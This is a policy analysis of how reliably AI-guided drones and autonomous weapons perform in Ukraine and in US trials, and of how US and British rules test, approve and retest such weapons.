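Steckler reports that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from roughly 10–20% to around 70–80%, citing CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). If the figures are right, a unit that used to launch five to ten drones for each one that reached its target now needs to launch only one or two.

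Steckler does not say how many flights the figures are based on, who counted them or over what period. Such wide, round ranges look more like estimates by people who fly or build the drones than trial results. These people know the work best, but many have an interest in a high number. Companies want to sell guidance modules, and Ukrainian officials want foreign governments to pay for more drones.

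Some of the improvement may be due to pilot skill, since the best units may have received guidance first. One analyst cited by Steckler estimates that at least 80% of a drone mission's success depends on the pilot's skill.

The success rate also depends on when the count begins. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, 40 crash or lose their link before the pilot can mark a target, and 45 of the other 60 reach their targets. The success rate is 75% if counted from when the pilot marks the target, but 45% if counted from launch.

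A unit could easily run a fair trial by fitting guidance to every second drone, giving both kinds to the same pilots, and counting every launch. If the true rates were 15% and 75%, twenty drones of each kind would almost certainly be enough to show the difference. Guidance probably helps a great deal because it directly addresses a common cause of failure, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

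A drone that reaches its target may also fail to destroy it. Steckler adds that these strikes are still imprecise, and a drone that hits the edge of a tank may leave it able to fight.

### Hitting the chosen target and choosing a lawful one

None of these rates measures whether the pilot chose a lawful target. Suppose pilots mistake a farmer's lorry for a military one in 4 of every 100 attacks, with or without guidance. If 15% of 1,000 unguided drones arrive, 150 hit the vehicle the pilot marked, and 6 of those vehicles are farmers' lorries. If 75% of 1,000 guided drones arrive, 750 hit the marked vehicle, and 30 of those vehicles are farmers' lorries.

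The unit could instead launch only 200 guided drones, which would produce the same 150 hits and 6 mistakes. Guidance therefore increases wrongful strikes only if the unit uses it to attack more vehicles. But armies usually want to attack more vehicles, so a large rise in the hit rate may come with more wrongful strikes, which the hit rate does not measure.

Terminal guidance can also remove a late chance to call off an attack. A pilot who still has the video feed may notice children beside the lorry and steer away. If the link fails, a guided drone continues to the lorry, where an unguided one would probably miss. Designers could make the drone abandon its attack when it loses the link, but this would remove the main benefit of terminal guidance.

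Automatic recognition would have to choose targets reliably as well as follow them. Steckler reports that the best object detectors perform roughly 30% worse on the small computers that drones can carry than in the laboratory. In Ukraine, detectors also have to deal with inflatable and plywood decoys, smokescreens, and cloaks that hide a soldier's heat. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but that "it can make mistakes", though he gave no error rate.

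### Repair during the war in Ukraine

Failures are easier to diagnose in FPV drones than in most munitions. The drone sends video to the pilot's goggles, so the unit can keep a recording after the drone has destroyed itself. If the target marker slides from a lorry to its shadow, the unit can send the recording to the developer, who can replay it, change the software and send back a new version.

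However, the recording ends when the control link fails, which is when the drone begins to guide itself. To find out why a drone then missed, the developer needs video from a second drone overhead, or a test in which engineers deliberately cut the link and store the drone's video on board.

The Ukrainian government has also cut the time needed to test and approve an unmanned system, from one to two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks now, according to Steckler. Two weeks is the minimum for approving a new system, so it can't be used to estimate how long developers usually need to correct a fault. Software changes can arrive sooner, but a unit may still need hours of engineering work to fit them to drones that different workshops built by hand or with 3D printers.

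Ukraine's fastest approvals now take about as long as the wartime Patriot correction of 1991, which reached Dhahran 15 days after the Army received the Israeli data.

This system tolerates failure because each drone is cheap. When Steckler asked one soldier about the risk of technology failing at the front, the soldier replied, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." The rule is sensible when a drone crashes, since the unit can see the loss and use another model, but it is much less useful when a drone picks the wrong targets, because the unit may believe that the attacks succeeded.

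Ukraine also has the advantage of using many drones, roughly 9,000 a day by Steckler's estimate. If one in 100 attacked with terminal guidance, there would be 90 such attacks a day and 1,260 in two weeks. If observers learned the outcome of every attack and found none that was wrongful, they could show with 95% confidence that the rate of wrongful attacks was below about 0.24%, even if developers replaced the software after those two weeks. Ukraine could therefore gather enough trials for a useful estimate, which most peacetime armies cannot, but somebody would have to identify what each drone hit.

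American companies have benefited from working in Ukraine. Steckler says many expensive American systems did badly early in the war, and attributes the Switchblade's poor performance to limited initial testing that left it unprepared for jamming. Some companies, including those of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, then developed and tested their drones on the battlefield. Schmidt's companies make models that have now flown thousands of missions. Companies whose drones never improved have probably left the market, so judging by the survivors overstates how often repair succeeds.

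Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in which correcting one problem in learned behaviour creates others. When researchers trained driverless vehicles on data from crashes, the vehicles learned to swerve so aggressively that they crashed more often.

### Stalled boats and a fire in Oregon

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported several failures of equipment from Anduril, an American company that makes drones and their control software. That May, the Navy had tried to operate a group of drone boats together off California, but more than a dozen rejected their commands and stopped in the water, where other vessels could have hit them. Sailors who took part warned of a risk to life. In August, a test of an Anduril interceptor, a drone designed to knock down other drones, started a fire that burned 22 acres in Oregon.

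Reuters had earlier described a separate accident off California, in which one drone boat stalled and another hit it and jumped over its deck. Two other companies had built these boats. Reuters attributed the Navy's problems to human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

Anduril replied to the Journal that engineers test equipment to find failures and that such problems are normal in development. Wood makes essentially the same argument about simulated drones, and it is largely right. Stopping is also reasonable for a boat that cannot process its commands, but it is dangerous when other vessels are close.

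Whether the reply holds depends on how well Anduril controlled the tests and what happened afterwards. A fire that covers 22 acres has spread beyond the test, and sailors who have to recover stalled boats are exposed to the boats' faults. To show that it had repaired the boats, Anduril would have to repeat the exercise on several occasions, since one bad message may stop all the boats that share software.

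### Project Convergence in the Mojave Desert

The US Army ran a much larger trial, Project Convergence Capstone 6, at Fort Irwin in California from 20 to 29 July 2026. DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*, the Army's own account, reports about 10,000 participants and more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations. The main purpose was to test a new command network, but soldiers also used drones to fight an American unit that played the enemy. In Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*, a British brigadier said the exercise was more demanding than a scripted simulation because the enemy was free to act.

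Heat caused many of the failures. The general in charge had told Breaking Defense (2026) before the exercise that the temperature had reached 106 degrees Fahrenheit (41 degrees Celsius), so the organisers expected problems with heat. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) describes soldiers laying T-shirts soaked in ice water over hot equipment. Anduril's Bolt-M, a small attack drone, overheated if it hovered too long while its operator searched for targets. The company gave soldiers a sheet of instructions for handling the overheating, and told DefenseScoop that it was speeding up changes to the drone's cooling, software and procedures.

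Another drone at the exercise, the Perimeter 8, was water-cooled, and a squadron commander said it worked by day and night. So engineers know how to keep a drone cool, but the cooling equipment adds weight, and the soldiers already had too much to carry. One team took a drone and 11 batteries to an observation post on the first day and arrived exhausted. The team later settled on two batteries, which made the load bearable but gave the drone less time in the air.

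Hills and jamming interrupted the links between soldiers and drones. Some soldiers had to carry an antenna uphill to restore a connection, although this could reveal their position. Jamming disturbed one drone's picture until its operator flew it higher. Hürriyet Daily News reports that a larger drone, the Shadow, kept its connection when the opposing force tried to disrupt it.

One operator reported no crashes at Fort Irwin since his team began using the antenna, but he did not say how many flights the team had made.

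Some apparent failures had other causes. A sergeant flew the Bolt-M less than half its advertised range of more than 12 miles, but soldiers also had to keep flights short because they shared the airspace with other aircraft. Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes a crew that waited for a drone's battery to charge and then took ten more minutes to launch it. Ukrainian soldiers can launch drones of that size in under a minute. The difference may be due to the drone, the crew's training or both.

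The Army kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would have to fight without their help. This made the trial more realistic but problems harder to diagnose. When a soldier described a 30-second delay in using the Rogue 1 drone, its maker, Teledyne, called the report "suspect" and complained that it had had little time to train the operators. Anduril told DefenseScoop that the Bolt-M was connected to the command network, but the soldiers who spoke to the publication said their drones were not connected or that they did not know whether they were.

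Army evaluators tried to settle such questions for the command network by comparing soldiers' complaints with digital records from the equipment. They said that manufacturers were correcting software between exercises and that the feedback loop was working, but they had no results to share. The Polish site GeekWeek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy* reports that the division's commander also saw a "significant improvement" in the network over earlier tests. He told reporters that the shared picture of friendly and enemy positions had worked well, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026). The evaluators and the commander saw the equipment at close range, but they were also responsible for making the programme succeed.

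The exercise revealed little about software that selects targets. Soldiers told DefenseScoop that they identified targets themselves from the camera picture, and one wanted better optics for this. Anduril replied that better sensors are often heavy or expensive, and that the Bolt-M has to be cheap enough to lose. According to Sky News Arabia, soldiers used their drones only for short periods and did not fully use the autonomous functions. Although the exercise lasted ten days and involved thousands of troops, it may therefore have produced only a few hours of evidence about autonomy.

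### Four vehicles at Fort Knox

In a smaller trial in October 2026, software played a larger part in finding targets. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent four driverless ground vehicles across a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. The vehicles searched for enemy forces as a team, but a human operator had to approve any engagement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

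The Spanish news site OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* describes an exercise with four autonomous DARPA vehicles at Fort Knox. Satellite pictures produced a simulated warning, and the operator assigned the mission to the vehicles. The leading vehicle drove up a hill, detected a possible target and stopped to wait for orders, while two others moved forward to cover it. A simulated rocket then hit a target about 275 metres away.

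The vehicles drove themselves and detected and tracked targets on their own. For each detection, the operator received a small picture cropped from the vehicle's view and decided whether to attack. The operator can prevent a mistaken attack if the error is visible in the picture. But a close crop of a lorry might leave out the hospital gate behind it, and the operator receives no picture of a target that the software has missed.

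One successful demonstration is very weak evidence of reliability, because at 95% confidence it rules out only failure rates above 95%. DARPA had previously tested parts of the system at the companies' own sites, so the main achievement was making the whole chain work once in the field. The agency planned another test with soldiers in December. It could learn more about target selection if it recorded how many detections the operators rejected, how many of those rejections were correct, and how many targets the vehicles passed without detecting.

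The vehicles came from RACER, a programme that develops software for off-road driving. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) credits years of aggressive testing with the Army and Marine Corps for its progress. ExecutiveGov reports the agency's claim that RACER vehicles adapt to unfamiliar terrain in about a day, whereas earlier systems needed weeks of retraining. If independent tests confirm this, it will be good evidence that repeated trials can improve driving. Driving is easier to check than target selection because driving errors usually have visible results, such as a vehicle stuck in a ditch.

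An Army Research Laboratory simulation tested whether people could supervise a mixed group of vehicles and aircraft. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that 13 soldiers spent two weeks operating a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles and several aircraft against human-controlled opponents. The soldiers coordinated well, and their reported workload stayed stable as missions became more complex. The article notes that the simulation did not show that soldiers could do the same in a real brigade. A stable workload also does not show that supervisors notice wrong targets.

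### What slows feedback in American forces

American engineers know how to run the same repair cycle as Ukrainian ones, but Steckler finds obstacles at almost every step. The first is that bad news may not reach senior leaders. From 2014, the Army paired Shadow drones with Apache helicopters. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache could handle. Some units left it behind when they went to war, but the Army continued the pairing until 2025. Steckler, whose own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the project, blames the lack of a channel for junior leaders' concerns and a culture that promotes people who report success.

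His account is useful because he saw the programme from inside, though it reflects one participant's frustration. The operators had already found the failures, so they would have learned little from a formal test.

Engineers also lack data for diagnosing failures. An Army project manager said in 2024 that data for training AI was scattered and unlabelled, and a Navy technology officer said the fleet captured only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produced.

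Crews may delay installing a repair even after it is finished. A defence official told Steckler that a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update during the fighting with the Houthis in 2024 because he was unsure about relying on it in combat. The captain may well have been right, since the update could have introduced new faults. This suggests that crews need time to try an update before they depend on it.

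Formal testing takes longer for larger machines. The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 and flew it a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. Accidents grounded it for months in 2020, and the Navy decided to give it up in 2024. Steckler thinks that cheap drones can be tested in the field and updated quickly, as in Ukraine, but that complex aircraft should probably get years of evaluation. He opposes making deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office, which lost most of its staff in 2025.

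Steckler expects a major war to remove many, but not all, of these delays. Testers would still have to show that a machine could choose targets without a pilot, and they could do that only as fast as people could evaluate its choices.

### Which failures repair has reduced

The failures fall into four kinds, and the evidence of improvement differs greatly between them.

| Kind of failure | Examples | Repairs | Public evidence that failures fell |
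|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Loose wire on SWORDS, overheating drones | Duplicate wiring, better cooling | Credible in single cases, but no failure rates before and after |
| Communications | Jamming, links lost behind hills | Fibre-optic cable, antennas, terminal guidance | Strongest, with reported arrival rates rising from 10–20% to 70–80% |
| Software integration | Stalled boats, drones perhaps not on the network | New software between exercises | Statements by evaluators and commanders, without counts |
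| Target selection | Decoys, pilots who misread a poor picture | More training data, human approval | None |

The war in Ukraine has tested drone communications through heavy use against a real enemy. Terminal guidance makes a broken link matter less, though it does not restore it. A growing number of pilots avoid the problem by flying drones that unroll a fibre-optic cable, since a jammer cannot interrupt a signal inside it. The cable keeps the human pilot in control, and its popularity suggests that soldiers do not yet trust software to replace the pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

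Hardware faults are usually visible and their causes familiar, so it is reasonable to expect repairs to work. Steckler mentions catapults in Ukraine that break after about 20 launches. A stronger catapult might last for 200, and a unit could confirm this within weeks by counting launches. However, hardware faults recur whenever an army moves to a new climate or buys a new model.

Integration faults are harder to count because each exercise joins a different set of machines. The general's praise for the network in the Mojave may be justified, but checking it would require repeating the same tasks with the old and new versions and counting each version's failures.

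Evidence on target selection is lacking for two reasons. People still choose most targets, so software can have caused few of the errors in selecting them. When software does contribute, a wrongful strike may look like a success. The absence of published failures could therefore mean that the software is very good, that it is rarely used, or that nobody has noticed its mistakes.

### The missing count of wrongful attacks

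No armed force regularly publishes the rate of wrongful attacks per use for any of these weapons, though counts of strikes exist. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College paper, cites open-source trackers that documented roughly 2,800 strikes by the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, up to mid-2024. Such trackers depend largely on footage that one of the armies chose to release. They cannot count launches that nobody filmed, and an army has little reason to release footage of its drone hitting a civilian car.

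Ukraine collects video more systematically, because it awards units points for strikes they can prove and lets them exchange the points for equipment. This gives units a strong reason to submit video of their hits, but no reason to submit video of their misses or mistakes. An analyst could use the videos to study which vehicles the drones destroyed, but not to calculate an error rate.

A useful series would record every launch, with the software version, whether a person or a program chose the target, whether the drone reached it, and what the target turned out to be. The unit's logs could supply all but the last, which would require someone to investigate each strike.

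## How armed forces test and approve autonomous weapons

Armed forces could collect much of this missing evidence if their rules required it before a weapon entered service and throughout its use. The United States has some of the most detailed public rules. On paper, they require most of what the test-and-repair argument depends on, including realistic trials, retesting after changes and monitoring in use. But they set no maximum failure rate, and since 2025 the Pentagon has cut its independent testing office and sped up approvals.

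### What Directive 3000.09 requires of tests

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its testing rules apply however the department buys the weapon. Engineers must verify and validate the hardware and software, and testers must run realistic developmental and operational trials. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also complete each attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request more input from an operator.

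Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". They cannot write a test for a behaviour nobody has thought of, so in practice they would have to run the whole weapon in varied conditions and search the recordings for anything unexpected.

The directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and it requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Testing is supposed to be more rigorous when an unintended attack could do more harm. This is sensible, but one programme might require 299 flights without a wrongful attack and another 29, and both could claim to have followed the directive.

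### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them are the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

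Before development, the officials examine designs and plans. They check that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the developers have planned realistic tests. Before fielding, they check that testers have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, and that someone is ready to watch for changes in the environment, the data or the way soldiers use the weapon that could make it fail.

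The developers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in service. This requirement assumes that some faults will appear only after fielding, so it comes close to making the test-and-repair argument a condition of approval. But a laboratory demonstration would not show how long a correction takes to reach weapons in the field. Engineers corrected the Patriot's clock within days in 1991, but the correction then took ten days to reach Dhahran.

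The directive exempts many weapons from this senior review but not from testing. Drones with terminal guidance are exempt if an operator selects each target. A gun such as Phalanx is also exempt when an operator supervises it and it defends a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks by missiles or other equipment. A munition that searched for tanks on its own would need both approvals.

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not always clear. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation, but it does not explain whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one. If they may, their software has to do almost the same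 work as the imaginary munition's, but no senior official has to review it first.

A weapon's classification can also depend on how a unit uses it. Just Security reports that Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as operator-supervised, though its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. Switching off the operator's final approval could turn an exempt weapon into one that needs review, with no change to its classifier. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval, so the safeguard relies on commanders following that rule rather than on the weapon's design.

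In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not mention the testing rules. Human Rights Watch (2023), with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make the reviews transparent. They also pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones too. Unless the Pentagon publishes its reviews, outsiders cannot tell how often the officials have rejected a weapon or what evidence satisfied them.

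### Retesting after a change

After the first round of operational testing, the directive requires the programme to collect data from the weapon and to test every further change to make sure critical safety features have not become worse. The amount of retesting depends partly on the weapon's "operating states" and on its state transition matrix, a table of how it can move from one state to another.

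The tank-hunting munition might have four states: searching, tracking, attacking and disarmed. If an update adds a fifth, in which the munition circles and waits for a second munition, testers have to examine its behaviour in that state. An update that lets the munition go back from attacking to searching changes the transition matrix, so the whole weapon may need another operational test.

Retraining the classifier can change which vehicles the munition attacks without adding a state or changing a transition. Engineers must still test the retrained classifier under the general rule on changes, but the rules on states would not require them to repeat the full trials. This is probably the weakest part of the directive's retesting scheme for a weapon whose worst errors come from a neural network.

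The conditions for a new senior review are better suited to a frequently updated weapon. Officials must review the weapon again if its algorithms, targets, missions, environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those they approved. A munition with a small update every fortnight would receive 26 in a year, and each might seem insubstantial. Under the directive, officials compare the modified weapon with the approved one, so the small changes should count together. This comparison requires someone to keep the approved version and run both versions on the same recordings.

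### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War until 3 September to issue it and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by late October, though it could have issued one without announcing it.

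The memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, but it also calls for "rigorous" testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for this work and called for a plan that includes a test range for AI. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. This definition includes no probability or length of time, so it gives testers nothing to measure and treats a munition that attacks the wrong vehicle once in 10,000 flights the same as one that does so once in ten.

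Another provision, which could do more for reliability, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Without this rule, a supplier could replace the munition's classifier, and the army might not know that its earlier test flights no longer showed how the munition would perform.

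The revised directive could soon govern many more weapons. NDTV reports that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes future AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Congress may also intervene, as a Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

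### How the 2025 guidebook breaks a weapon into parts

The directive requires programmes to test but does not explain how. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) collects methods for government test teams, but it is not binding.

Its summary lists several difficulties. Requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test, and test data may be unrealistic or unavailable. Measures of how well people and autonomous machines work together are not yet mature. "Black box" components, whose inner workings testers cannot follow, "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios". Because no operator is in continuous control, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designers, developers and testers.

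The admission about black boxes is relevant to the premise that test results carry over to war. If testers do not know how a component will perform in untested scenarios, they cannot certify it for those scenarios. They can still test more scenarios or limit the damage the component can do.

The guidebook recommends breaking the mission and the system into parts, testing them in repeated rounds and combining the evidence. Testers of the munition might divide its mission into searching, recognising a vehicle, checking that an attack is permitted, diving, and breaking off when told to. They would start testing each part early, in simulation, then use real equipment as it became available, and return to simulation whenever a trial exposed a failure.

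The guidebook calls the mixture "live, virtual, and constructive testing". In a live test, real people use real equipment. In a virtual test, real people use simulators, and in a constructive test both the people and the equipment are simulated. The guidebook also lists surrogate platforms. For example, testers could carry the munition's camera and computer over busy roads in a piloted aircraft and collect thousands of pictures without launching the munition.

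Dividing the mission can save a great deal of flying. Suppose it has five steps and fails if any of them fails. If the steps fail independently with probabilities p₁ to p₅, the chance that a mission succeeds is

R = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

If testers try each step *n* times, the chance of seeing no failure is R^*n*, the same as for *n* complete missions. So 299 successful trials of every step support the claim that missions fail less than 1% of the time as well as 299 successful flights would. Testers can run most of the step trials on a bench.

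Besides independence, this requires testing each step with the input that the previous step would have given it in flight. The munition that dived at a bus because its classifier's label was out of date shows how that can go wrong. Testers therefore still need complete flights, but they can design them to look for failures between steps instead of measuring each step again.

The guidebook's methods include the assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to the evidence for it. For example, the claim that the munition will not attack outside its permitted area might depend on a mathematical proof, 50 flights and an inspection of the code. If a reviewer sees that only simulation supports the claim that it recognises ambulances, they can ask for real pictures. After an update, engineers can also use the assurance case to find which claims relied on the part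 they changed.

Other entries in the guidebook address problems that earlier researchers had raised. "Cognitive instrumentation" records what the software perceives and decides while it runs, which Tate and Sparrow had wanted for diagnosis. The guidebook also includes run-time monitors, which it calls "runtime assurance", and covers testing after the military accepts the weapon.

### Licensing a weapon task by task

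Traditional testing moves from developmental to operational trials and ends with a single decision on whether to field the system. The Institute for Defense Analyses argues that such testing cannot cover every situation in which an autonomous system might have to make a decision. If so, testers cannot collect all the evidence that a single fielding decision would need.

Under staged licensing, the military replaces that decision with a series of narrower ones. It first licenses the system for a few tasks in a few conditions, then adds more as evidence accumulates, much as an air force clears a new pilot for daytime flights before night flights. The guidebook lists a similar method called "task-based certification".

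An army might first license the munition for open desert, then for roads that carry only military traffic, and much later for roads near villages. Each licence needs evidence about its own conditions, so desert flights could not justify the village licence. The army would have to collect evidence for villages separately, for instance by flying disarmed munitions along village roads during the desert stage.

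Licensing a weapon separately for each task also gives a bad weapon several chances to pass, as retesting after repairs does. If an army offers ten licences and requires 299 flights without a failure for each, a munition that fails on 1% of flights in every task has about a 40% chance of wrongly gaining at least one. To reduce that chance to 5%, the army would have to require 525 flights without a failure for each task.

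Licensing weapons for particular environments only works if units respect the licences. Directive 3000.09 already directs commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing and certification. A unit under attack may still send a munition licensed only for desert use into a town because it has nothing else, unless the designers have programmed the limits into the weapon. If an update changes the classifier, the army has to decide which licences to suspend, or it will be relying on test flights made with the old software.

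### What auditors found in ten AI projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined how closely the Pentagon follows its own guidelines on AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers the whole department, which reported 378 uses of AI that February. GAO surveyed officials from ten projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, these included software that identifies targets on the battlefield, processes surveillance and helps commanders make tactical decisions.

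Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the six "Responsible AI" tenets that the Pentagon issued in 2021. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.

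The last answer is not necessarily bad news, since teams are supposed to look for risks and one that reported none might have tested less. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because the classifier errors that tests miss can be found only by checking the system in use. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons that need senior approval to have a monitoring regime before they are fielded, so "don't know" would not be an acceptable answer at that stage.

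These answers do not measure how often the Pentagon breaks its rules. Ten projects are fewer than 3% of the total, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The tenets come from a memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told the reporter that the memo was not a department instruction. The officials were also describing their own work, so they might have been too generous.

GAO also found that the office responsible for the guidelines was understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten positions as of February 2026, and that the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its Responsible AI plan by April. A council meant to help different parts of the department solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials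 from four parts of the department told GAO that they had difficulties during those months that more collaboration could have eased.

The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staff shortage. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had done neither by 22 October, eight days after the report came out. That is too soon to count as a refusal, but officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant positions while the office was being restructured.

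### Fewer testers and faster approvals

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation leads an office that is independent of the programmes it assesses. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees the standards for realistic trials, approves the test plans of major programmes, sets standards for collecting data after fielding, and directs how much retesting a changed weapon needs. In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46, saying that a review had found redundant and non-essential work. The office's duties under the directive did not change.

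The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first and lets officials waive testing requirements that are not set by statute. This could affect much of the system described above, because Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute. Federal law does require major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before full-scale production. But programmes for cheap drones often cost too little to count as major, so their testing requirements are easier to waive, even though armies are likely to use these drones in the largest numbers.

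In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth defended faster approval by arguing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He applied this argument in a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Approvers must accept relevant test results from other services and agencies, and must issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

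Installing a weapon without a full test can sometimes save lives. Suppose drones kill two people a month at a base and a new gun would prevent one of those deaths each month. During a three-month test, three people would die whom the gun would have saved. Suppose also that there is a one in ten chance that the gun has a fault that would kill 20 people before anyone corrected it. A test that was certain to find the fault would save two lives on average, so the base should install the gun at once. If the chance is one in five, the test would save four lives on average, so the base should test first. But without some testing, nobody knows which of these chances is closer to the truth.

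Reusing test results also makes sense when the conditions match. The memo bars a service from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Because that rule is narrow, it saves time without losing much evidence. The broader instruction to use other organisations' results for commanders "facing the same threat" needs more care. A gun that fired safely at drones over a desert base may face the same drones beside a city airport, with many more aircraft it must not shoot at.

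The memo also requires an official who rejects a request to sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. Officials who do not answer within 30 days will be reported to Hegseth's office. Neither account mentions a similar duty to explain an approval. Officials may therefore find it easier to approve a doubtful weapon than to refuse it, even though the memo does not authorise compromises to public safety or the safety of service members.

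Critics of the push for speed reply that good testing helps armed forces adopt AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be treated as the same thing as "operationally effective AI", because testing shows operators a system's strengths and limits. This argument fits the case of the warship captain who put off an AI-based update because he was unsure of it. GAO has also treated testing and speed as compatible. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO made 13 recommendations in December 2025 to modernise the Pentagon's testing policies so that troops could get weapons sooner.

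New organisations may soon take over much of the testing. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems will handle developmental testing, and that a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests.

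Putting testers and users in one organisation could shorten the repair cycle, as it seems to have done in Ukraine. But a task force whose job is to deploy autonomous weapons has a reason to pass them. The F-22's designers and the Patriot's managers believed in their systems, and someone outside the programme is more likely to ask what happens when an aircraft crosses the International Date Line or a missile battery runs for 20 hours. An independent office could still check the task force's results if it had enough staff and received the raw data.

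### Legal reviews and rules outside the United States

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The policy applies to AI throughout the armed forces rather than to a category of weapon, and includes software that only advises people. It requires projects to manage ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for this. It would cover a classifier that suggested targets to a pilot, whereas in the United States a drone using that classifier could be exempt from the senior review because the pilot made the choice. The British policy is broader, but it doesn't set a general failure rate either.

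Britain also has a treaty obligation to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews, including of modifications. A weapon that needs senior approval gets a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

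Legal reviewers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target. For a rifle, they can answer mostly from its design and accuracy, because the soldier decides whom to shoot. For an autonomous tank-hunting munition, they need to know how often it mistakes buses for tanks in the traffic it is likely to meet. Any gap in the tests therefore limits what they can approve. If testers tried the munition only in open country, reviewers could approve it for use there but would have no basis for approving it in towns.

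Hegseth's memo on counter-drone weapons generally allows ten days for a legal review, counted from when the reviewers receive the necessary information. That may be enough time to read a complete set of results, but it is too short to order new trials, so a reviewer who finds a gap in the results must be free to pause the deadline or restrict the approval.

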